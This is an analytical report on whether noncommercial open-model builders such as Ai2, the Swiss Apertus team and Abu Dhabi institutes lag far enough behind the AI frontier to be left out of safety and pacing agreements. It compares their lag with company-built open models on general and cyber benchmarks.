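# Do noncommercial open AI models lag too far behind the frontier to matter for coordination?

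## Noncommercial open model builders and the argument that they can be ignored

Companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them sell access to those models. A smaller set of nonprofits, universities and state-funded institutes trains models and publishes them for anyone to download. Leading companies have signed joint safety commitments, and some proposals from 2026 would have them slow down together. Noncommercial builders matter to AI governance because most of them are outside such agreements. A common reply is that their absence does no harm because their models are too weak to undermine them. Whether that is right depends on how fast these builders progress, what they can afford, and what an agreement is supposed to achieve.

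### Weights, open weights and fully open models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next, using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in its predictions. Most developers then do further training, called post-training, to turn the model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that can operate software. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

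OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the files of their leading models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems closed because a hidden procedure turns the user's input into text. It defines a model as open-weight when the developer provides the complete weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Developers cannot recall published weights, because copies stay on other people's machines.

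A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights, so outsiders can study how it was made and, given the hardware, repeat the training. Most well-known open models come with only the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, puts Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi in this open-weight group. He places the chip maker Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia releases much of the training data but not all of it. The browser maker Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

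### A nonprofit, a university consortium and a state institute

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a Seattle nonprofit whose main language models are called Olmo. Lambert, who helped build them, dates the first to February 2024 and Olmo 3, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, to November 2025. Ai2 publishes the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), the institute justifies the effort by the research it allows. For instance, one team used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look larger than it is. Ai2 says it is "not here to make profits".

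The technical universities EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich build Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and the Swiss Confederation funds it, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). They trained the first version on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, using 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) from more than 1,000 languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. SATW's *Compliant by design* reports that the training used more than 4,000 Nvidia chips for several months and that the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In July 2026, CSCS and the universities announced version 1.5 (CSCS, 2026). The team continued training the old weights, with 2 trillion further tokens for the larger model, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

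The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is the state-owned applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, and it has published the Falcon models since 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Its 2026 releases include small and specialised models. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) covered one of them in January, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, a tenth as many as the larger Apertus model. In October the institute released a model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic, which *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents.

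OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes another builder, a consortium that trains on supercomputers in several European countries. The largest recent release came from IFM, a research institute at Abu Dhabi's AI university. In September 2026 it published K2 Horizon, a family of six fully open models ranging from one small enough for a smartwatch to one with 375 billion parameters, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Combs (2026) ranks them as the largest such models in the headline *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

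### Training compute, frontier and lag

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation for language models multiplies three numbers: six operations, the number of weights and the number of training tokens. For the larger version of the first Apertus this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

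The cost of a training run depends largely on compute, which determines how many chips the builder needs and for how long. How good the model is also depends on the training methods, which improve over time, so a later developer gets more from the same number of operations. Researchers therefore also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. If methods become twice as efficient, a builder with the same hardware has twice the effective compute.

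The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. Most measurements count only publicly available models, so they can understate the frontier when companies have more capable models internally. Lag is the time between the frontier first reaching a level of capability and another model or group reaching it. If a frontier model first solves a certain class of problems in January and a nonprofit's model does so in October, the nonprofit's lag at that level is nine months.

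Mozilla says open models lag closed ones by about four months, citing the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mozilla's own calculation, from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, gives 4.4 months. Both figures compare the best open models with the best closed ones, and the best open models come from companies such as Moonshot AI. Neither figure measures the lag of Ai2 or the Swiss universities, which could be much further behind.

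### Who counts as noncommercial

A noncommercial builder here means an organisation that trains models but does not sell them as its main business, regardless of who funds it. For example, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia jointly fund Ai2's work on open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in more people training models on its chips, but Ai2 qualifies as noncommercial because it gives the results away.

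G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is commercial because it sells technology, even though the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, is among its shareholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but it is also commercial because it now relies on selling its models.

TII is a less clear case of a noncommercial builder. *UAE-based Technology Innovation Institute launches $300 million Falcon Foundation* (TechMoran) describes the non-profit foundation it set up for open models. But TII also distributes Falcon through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon (2025) announced a partnership involving TII and AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that sells AI products to businesses. TII still counts as noncommercial here because its main work is research for a government council, though a stricter definition would exclude it. Apertus has weaker commercial ties. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner,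 as the Swiss AI Initiative notes in *Open weights, open data, open science*, and offers the model on its own platform.

Nor does "noncommercial" mean the same as "fully open". Hugging Face, a company, publishes the SmolLM models with their data and code.

For anyone drafting an agreement, whether a builder is labeled noncommercial may matter less than who can give it orders. Abu Dhabi's government could presumably commit TII to an agreement with a single decision. Nobody has that kind of authority over Ai2, and the US government would need to pass a law or attach conditions to a grant to bind it.

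### The Seoul commitments and the one state institute that signed

Agreements among developers have so far been voluntary and have dealt with safety practice. In 2023, several US companies accepted principles that the White House promoted, and the G7 countries drew up a code of conduct. The broadest example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a framework stating which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If no safeguard could do so, signatories promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

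The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists TII among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, beside Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and G42. It calls all sixteen "companies", which is wrong or at least loose in TII's case. On 7 February 2025, the government added four names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, all of which are companies. Ai2, the Swiss universities and Abu Dhabi's AI university appear in neither group. The claim that noncommercial builders stand outside the agreements therefore has at least one exception, TII, among the twenty signatories.

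This exception may not count for much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists TII in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (undated) as one of six signatories that had agreed to publish a framework but had not yet done so. G42 published its own in February 2025, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). The wording of the commitments may partly explain TII's missing framework. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all their references to models are limited to that class. The duties therefore barely apply to a signatory whose models trail the frontier. METR evidently still considers TII's framework due, but since TII has no frontier model, the framework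 would have little to cover.

The Seoul agreement thus exempts any model behind the frontier, whoever made it, and so leaves out lagging developers. This exemption is easy to defend for commitments about testing and safeguards, but it is riskier in a pacing agreement, in which leading developers limit how fast they advance the frontier. Signatories would give up speed, while outsiders (developers not bound by the agreement) would not.

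### The argument in three premises

Spelled out, the case for ignoring noncommercial builders runs as follows.

1. Noncommercial builders are far behind the frontier.
2. They will stay far behind.
3. A developer that far behind cannot defeat the purpose of an agreement.

Therefore, leaving them out of an agreement costs little.

The argument that noncommercial open model builders can be ignored holds only if every one of them is far behind the frontier. If a single institute were two months behind, the argument would fail even if the average lag were two years, so the relevant evidence is about the builder with the shortest lag. Ignoring these builders would be convenient, because negotiators would have fewer parties to deal with and universities could keep publishing without being subject to a new regime.

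Premise 1 would be false if any noncommercial builder had a model close to the frontier in a capability that the agreement is meant to control. The evidence on Apertus favours the premise. The German technology outlet heise online concluded in *Apertus tested*, based on the developers' own report, that the first version could not compete with the best models of its day. The Swiss academy also puts it far below rivals with much larger investments. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that a year after its launch the model had been downloaded more than four million times and was still weak on key tasks. But Apertus is only one project, and it is a general chatbot. A model for a narrow field such as biology could be near the frontier of its field even if its builder has no comparable language model.

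Premise 2 would be false if a builder obtained much more compute, found methods that need much less of it, or gained time because the frontier slowed. Some builders are not trying to catch up. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". By contrast, IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that K2 Horizon should show that openness and competitive performance can go together. Builders could also pool their resources, and in September 2026 the Apertus team reported on a summit of open-model builders with the motto "Blueprints for Global Collaboration". A slower frontier is the most awkward possibility for defenders of the premise, because a pacing agreement would slow the frontier, and a lag that has held steady while the leaders race may then shrink.

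Premise 3 would be false if an agreement's purpose could fail without any outsider coming near the frontier. If the signatories mainly want assurance that nobody will overtake them while they hold back, a builder two years behind is no threat. But they may instead want to keep a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, out of general circulation. That ability requires a fixed level of capability, so a builder two years behind reaches it two years late and, if it publishes the weights, makes it permanently available to everyone. This concern already applies to models well short of the frontier. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that open models like Apertus could help defend against cyberattacks and that criminals could exploit the same capabilities. A fully open release also includes the training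 recipe, which a developer with more chips could run at a larger scale than the original builder could.

"Far behind" therefore has no meaning in the argument without a specific length of time. An eighteen-month lag might be ample for an agreement that only needs to allow a year of safety research, but useless for one meant to hold indefinitely.

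## How the lag of open models is measured

To put a number of months on "far behind", researchers compare release dates. They

1. score open and closed models on a common scale;
2. take an open model and note the day its weights became public;
3. look back for the first closed model with an equal or higher score;
4. count the days between the two dates.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier range from about three to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests and disagree about what counts as catching up.

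### A common scale

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks for models, is useful only for a while. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, testers move on to harder material, so an open model from 2026 and a closed one from 2023 may share no test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this with a formula in which each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

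expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Fitting the formula to all the known scores gives a value of C for every model. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, because other models' scores link the tests. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

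The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Intelligence Index that combines tests resembling current uses of AI, such as coding and office work. The tests change from version to version. Version 5, from October, added two benchmarks, upgraded three and dropped three, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from version 4. The company launched a separate Progress Index, with one continuous scale, for comparisons over time.

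### Days behind and points behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the method to the Progress Index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model that day was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. Nobody published a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had been released two days earlier and was 177 days behind.

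| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December | Points behind the closed leader (368) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days | 31 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days | 45 |

The lag at release is how old a capability is on the day it becomes free to download. The current lag also includes the time since that release, so it grows daily and falls when someone publishes a better open model. Its average over a year is therefore higher than the typical lag at release. For example, an open model that starts 64 days behind and stays the best open model for three months is about 109 days behind on average over that period.

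When a company releases a stronger closed model, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in days stays the same because it is counted from an older model's release.

Both lags are calculated from the date of a closed model that an open model has already matched. Nobody can yet measure how long an open model will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader on 3 December. If the newest closed models are an unusually large improvement, the wait could be longer than past lags.

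Raschka's chart goes back to May 2024, and several of the main open-weight models on it were two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Epoch AI gave the same Llama model no lag, because it rated the model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of that summer. Llama scored about two points lower on Epoch's index, but Epoch treated a difference that small as noise.

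### Average lags in general capability

Before Epoch AI had an index, it measured the lag on individual benchmarks and got figures from 5 to 22 months. Its first estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in October 2025, covered the period since January 2023. For each ECI level that both open and closed models had reached, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, then averaged the results. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch rounded to three months in its headline. The gap in ECI scores was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

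In May 2026 Epoch AI changed the procedure. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To test for significance, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

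That generous rule gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. A third of the six-month lag therefore depends on how one treats near ties, which are common. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 with an interval from about 148 to 159, which includes the 158.2 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later.

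The gap averaged 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, so six months looks like the better estimate of the open models' lag in early 2026. The rise from three months to four between Epoch's two estimates is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the procedure had changed and four months lies well inside the interval of the earlier estimate.

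Trend lines in the lag are even less reliable. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, started from a popular chart of the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin then did the same for each of 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run. The average lag across them was just under five months, and its trend line was almost flat. On the predicted date, Raschka found the open leader 93 days behind, although on the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index.

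The task lengths behind Mozilla's 4.4 months come from METR. They give the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the open models are improving faster. The ratio between the two sides confirms which is which. In 4.4 months a closed model's task length should grow by a factor of

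2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74,

and 1.74 is the ratio Mozilla reports between closed and open models. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. Dborin's exercise is a good reason not to count on it, and Mozilla itself describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction.

### The lag in hacking ability

For an agreement meant to keep hacking tools out of circulation, the relevant lag is in cyber capabilities, not on a general index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

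AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

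AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It has less confidence in the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

Epoch AI built a cyber version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits (working attacks on software flaws). According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on that index. Lyptus Research found a similar lag, 5.7 months, by measuring the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. The Decoder reports that this length has also doubled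 every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. But the result depends on how much computing each model may use during the test. With ten million tokens instead of two million, the task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. On Epoch's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI cautioned that the results behind its narrower range could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat these jumps.

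*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, is strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. The post comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and it does not establish that the two models are equally good. Still, the five-month lag is close to the other cyber estimates, even though Mythos Preview was an exceptional jump in capability.

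### Public and private tests

Once a benchmark's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. A developer can also tune a model towards a well-known test without training on its questions. In both cases, the model's score rises more than its ability. Testers guard against this by keeping the questions or the answers secret.

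Open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks with about 110 usable comparisons, the best open models of 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Each comparison measures the months between the first closed model to reach a given score, such as 45%, and the first open model to reach it. On both sets of tests, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

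The difference of about four months probably overstates the effect of leaks. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. Some of the "private" tests are only partly private, and closed developers have had more access to a few of them than open developers, which would raise the closed models' scores. But the public tests favor open models, so an estimate of the lag based only on them is likely to be too short.

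Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may understate the true lag, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which puts 60% of the weight on tests with secret questions or answers, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Secrecy doesn't explain all of that nine-point increase, since the new version also has different and harder tasks.

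Leaks may distort a gap in points more than a lag in days. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to adjust AI service prices for quality. Removing the benchmarks with signs of leakage left the ranking of the models almost intact (0.998, where 1 would be identical), but changed the distances between them enough to shift the resulting price trend substantially. A gap in points depends on those distances, while a lag in days depends only on which closed models rank above a given open one. This is some reason to prefer days, but not a conclusive one, because Zhu's ranking covers strong and weak models alike, and near the top a change of two or three places can add months to a lag.

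### Uneven skills

An average lag also combines skills where open models are far behind with skills where they lead. Dborin found that the lag in coding had fallen from fifteen months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests, which was higher than any closed model. On a related test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, against 63% for the best closed model.

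Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had a similar profile. On 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they probably favour its model. Even so, Kimi K3 beat a newer closed model on a third of them, despite being 95 days behind overall. The gap was much larger in a test reported by Mozilla, where models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

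The measured lag therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. Open models look close to the frontier on an index with a lot of coding, and further away on one that emphasises long documents or images. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a benchmark in which models reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

### Models that companies keep unreleased

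All of these estimates leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch AI gives this as its second reason for thinking its own figure is too short. Leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Fasano and colleagues describe, for example, how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. If a company has a model for three months before anyone outside can test it, a lag measured from the model's release date is three months shorter than one measured from when the company first had it.

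Open developers also delay their releases. When Artificial Analysis published version 5 on 27 October, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out eight days later. The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader if Kimi is counted, and 26 points behind if only models with downloadable weights are. Raschka's lag at release includes this waiting time, so it correctly measures when a capability becomes available to everyone but slightly understates Moonshot's skill at building models.

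Which frontier to measure open models against depends on the agreement. For an agreement that limits what companies develop internally, the relevant lag is between the best open model and the best private model. That lag is longer than any published estimate, but by an unknown amount.

### A minimum for noncommercial builders

Like Mozilla's figures, all the other estimates compare companies' models and leave out noncommercial builders. The nearest exceptions are two older models, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, which Epoch AI credits to Tsinghua University as well as Z.ai. The estimates still give a minimum for the noncommercial lag, because a noncommercial open-weight model cannot be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model on the same scale. On Raschka's scale, that minimum was 93 days on 3 December, and the actual lag could be several times as long.

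## How far behind the noncommercial language models are

Ai2's Olmo 3 was roughly 11 to 14 months behind the closed frontier when it came out in November 2025. The best company-built open model at the time had been about three months behind when it was released. The Olmo 3 figure is an estimate inferred from comparisons with other models, because the main indexes cover noncommercial models poorly. The lag for K2 Horizon, the largest noncommercial release of 2026, is still unknown.

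### Missing scores

Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives no ECI score for Olmo 3, Apertus or Marin, a fully open model from Stanford. It also gives none for EuroLLM, a multilingual model from a group of European universities and companies, or for K2-V2, an earlier model from IFM, the Abu Dhabi institute behind K2 Horizon. It lists a version of Olmo 2 with 13 billion weights without a score.

The Intelligence Index has a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3.1 32B Thinkの知能、性能、料金の分析* shows no version 5 score for Ai2's strongest reasoning model and notes that it has no public API through which testers could send it questions. In December 2025, Ai2 had announced API access through partners. Hosting companies probably have little reason to keep serving a year-old model that few customers want.

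Older index scores still circulate, but they are hard to use. LLMBase's *ai2 Models* gives Olmo 3.1 32B Think 13.9 points, while Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* gives it 7.1 on an unspecified "previous version". *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4 with 51 points. If the 13.9 also comes from version 4, Olmo 3.1 had about a quarter of the points of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released one day earlier. Converting that gap into a length of time would require the scores of older closed models on the same version.

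### Olmo 2 32B against two closed models

Olmo 2 32B was the first fully open model to beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two inexpensive OpenAI models, according to Ai2 (2025). It came out on 13 March 2025, according to Design for Online's *OLMo 2 32B*. That was 21 months after the earliest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Epoch AI's table, which dates from 13 June 2023, and about 8 months after GPT-4o mini, which dates from 18 July 2024.

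The two answers differ because the closed models differ so much in age and strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 version scores 113 on the ECI, and GPT-4o mini scores 127. Once we know that a model beats GPT-4o mini, we learn nothing more about its lag from its also beating a much weaker model. Fully open models may also have taken less than 21 months to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, since Ai2's wording doesn't rule out an earlier one that beat GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4o mini.

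Eight months understates the lag, though, because GPT-4o mini was a cheap model that was already below the frontier when it came out. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 15 February 2024 scores 127.8, so the frontier had reached GPT-4o mini's level at least five months before its release. Counted from Gemini, Olmo 2 was 13 months behind. Comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo also understates the lag, because GPT-4 was already far above it in March 2023.

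| Closed model | ECI | Release | Time until Olmo 2 32B (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.0 | 14 March 2023 | 730 days |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June version) | 112.9 | 13 June 2023 | 639 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February version) | 127.8 | 15 February 2024 | 392 days |
| GPT-4o mini | 127.0 | 18 July 2024 | 238 days |

Even the 13-month figure is sensitive to small score differences, because the frontier barely moved in this period, rising from 126 points for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. GPT-4 scored only one point below GPT-4o mini, well within the margin of error, and counting that as a tie increases Olmo 2's lag from 13 months to 24. Epoch AI also has no score for GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, which may have reached GPT-4o mini's level before Gemini did.

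I would therefore treat 13 months as a reasonable central figure with a wide margin, and only if Ai2's own comparison holds up.

 Design for Online ranks Olmo 2 32B 290th of 365 models on the Artificial Analysis index and describes its coding and reasoning as limited.

### Olmo 3 between two scored models

Ai2's *Olmo 3* compares the model mainly with other open models, and Epoch AI has scored some of those or their close relatives. That is enough to put Olmo 3 32B Think, the larger reasoning version, within a range:

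1. It did better than Google's Gemma 3 27B, according to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*. Gemma 3 27B scores 131.1 on the ECI.
2. It did worse than Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, since Ai2 says only that it narrows the gap. Qwen3 32B has no ECI score, but a much larger Qwen3 model from the same day scores 139.7, and the smaller one is presumably no better.
3. Olmo 3 32B Think therefore belongs somewhere between 131 and 140.
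4. The first closed model to pass 131 was OpenAI's o1-mini, which scores 136.7 and came out on 12 September 2024 together with o1-preview. The first to pass 136.7 was o1, on 17 December 2024.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025. It was about 14 months (434 days) behind if its level is in the lower part of the range, and about 11 months (338 days) behind if it is in the upper part.

The gap in points implies a similar lag. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two days before Olmo 3, scores 153.5, which is 14 to 22 points above the range. At the Epoch AI rate of 14 points a year, that is 12 to 19 months of progress.

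Fourteen months seems likelier than eleven, because Olmo 3 is very uneven. Design for Online's *AllenAI* lists Artificial Analysis scores of 73.7 for its mathematics and 1.5 for its work as an agent. Olmo 3.1 32B Think has the same profile in LLMBase's figures:

| Test | What it covers | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | short programming problems | 69.5% |
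| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 59.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 6.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | long tasks on a computer's command line | 0% |

The mathematics score is among the best results for any noncommercial model here, and the zero on Terminal-Bench Hard is the worst. The method cannot estimate a lag from a zero, because every closed model scores at least zero. The Terminal-Bench result matters for agreements about hacking, because breaking into a network requires long sequences of commands like those it tests. A second zero, on a long-document test, is weaker evidence, because Olmo can take in only about 66,000 tokens at a time and the test may have exceeded that limit.

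Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 by training Olmo 3 for 21 more days with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 224 chips. Ai2 reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. But Olmo 3.1 scored 59.1% on GPQA, compared with 61% for Olmo 3, so the extra training seems to have done little for scientific knowledge. Olmo 3.1 was 12 or 15 months behind when it was released on 12 December 2025. Even if the extra training lifted it slightly above the range, o1 would still be the first closed model at its level, because o1 scores 142.8.

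Part of this lag came from a late release. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that the team wanted to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 and that it reacted too slowly to reasoning models. Releasing an equally good model in July would have shortened the lag by about four months. But the team used the extra time to train a bigger model, so the July version would probably have been weaker.

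### Apertus, Marin and the newer releases

The evidence for Apertus and Marin is thinner. Ai2 reports that Olmo 3's base model, the version before post-training, outperforms every other fully open base model, including Marin and Apertus, but is only competitive with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. If Apertus and Marin therefore score below Gemma 3's 131 points, the frontier had passed their level by September 2024, and they were at least 14 months behind on 20 November 2025. This assumes that post-training would not change the order, which is uncertain.

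Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, should be better than the first version, but it would have to be much better to shorten the lag. If it matched Olmo 3.1, it would have been at least 18 months behind the frontier on release, because the frontier had kept advancing.

The lags in the following table are calculations from Epoch AI's scores and dates, not figures that Epoch AI or the builders have published.

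| Model | Evidence on its level | First closed model at that level | Calculated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 32B | above GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro, if only slightly above | about 13 months at release |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | between Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B | o1-mini or o1 | 14 or 11 months at release |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | somewhat above Olmo 3 | o1-mini or o1 | 15 or 12 months at release |
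| Apertus 70B and Marin | base models below Olmo 3's | o1-mini or an earlier model | at least 14 months in November 2025 |
| K2-V2 and EuroLLM | no ECI score | unknown | unknown |
| K2 Horizon | newer than Epoch AI's table | unknown | unknown |

All the comparisons behind these figures come from builders or from public tests. The longer lag that *How far behind are open models?* found on private tests may well apply to noncommercial models too. However, Ai2 publishes its training data, so outsiders can search it for leaked test questions, which they cannot do with Qwen or Kimi.

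### Comparisons among small models

Many noncommercial builders never try to match the largest closed models, so comparing their models with small closed ones may seem fairer. This is difficult because OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its small models. The nearest substitute is to compare Olmo with the cheaper models that companies sell under names such as "mini" and "nano".

The result then depends on the version:

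- Olmo 2 32B was 8 months behind GPT-4o mini, the first small OpenAI model at that level.
- Olmo 3 32B Think was 14 months behind o1-mini. If it is in the upper part of its range, the first small OpenAI model at its level was o3-mini, and the lag is just under 10 months.
- Against the cheapest versions alone, Olmo 3 was only three and a half months behind. GPT-4.1 nano scores 130.9, just below Olmo 3's range, and GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, scores 141.0, just above it.

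The lag of three and a half months is the most favourable figure for Ai2, but it compares Ai2's largest Olmo 3 model with OpenAI's smallest. The companies were far ahead, since OpenAI's cheapest model was already stronger than Olmo 3 three months before Olmo 3 came out.

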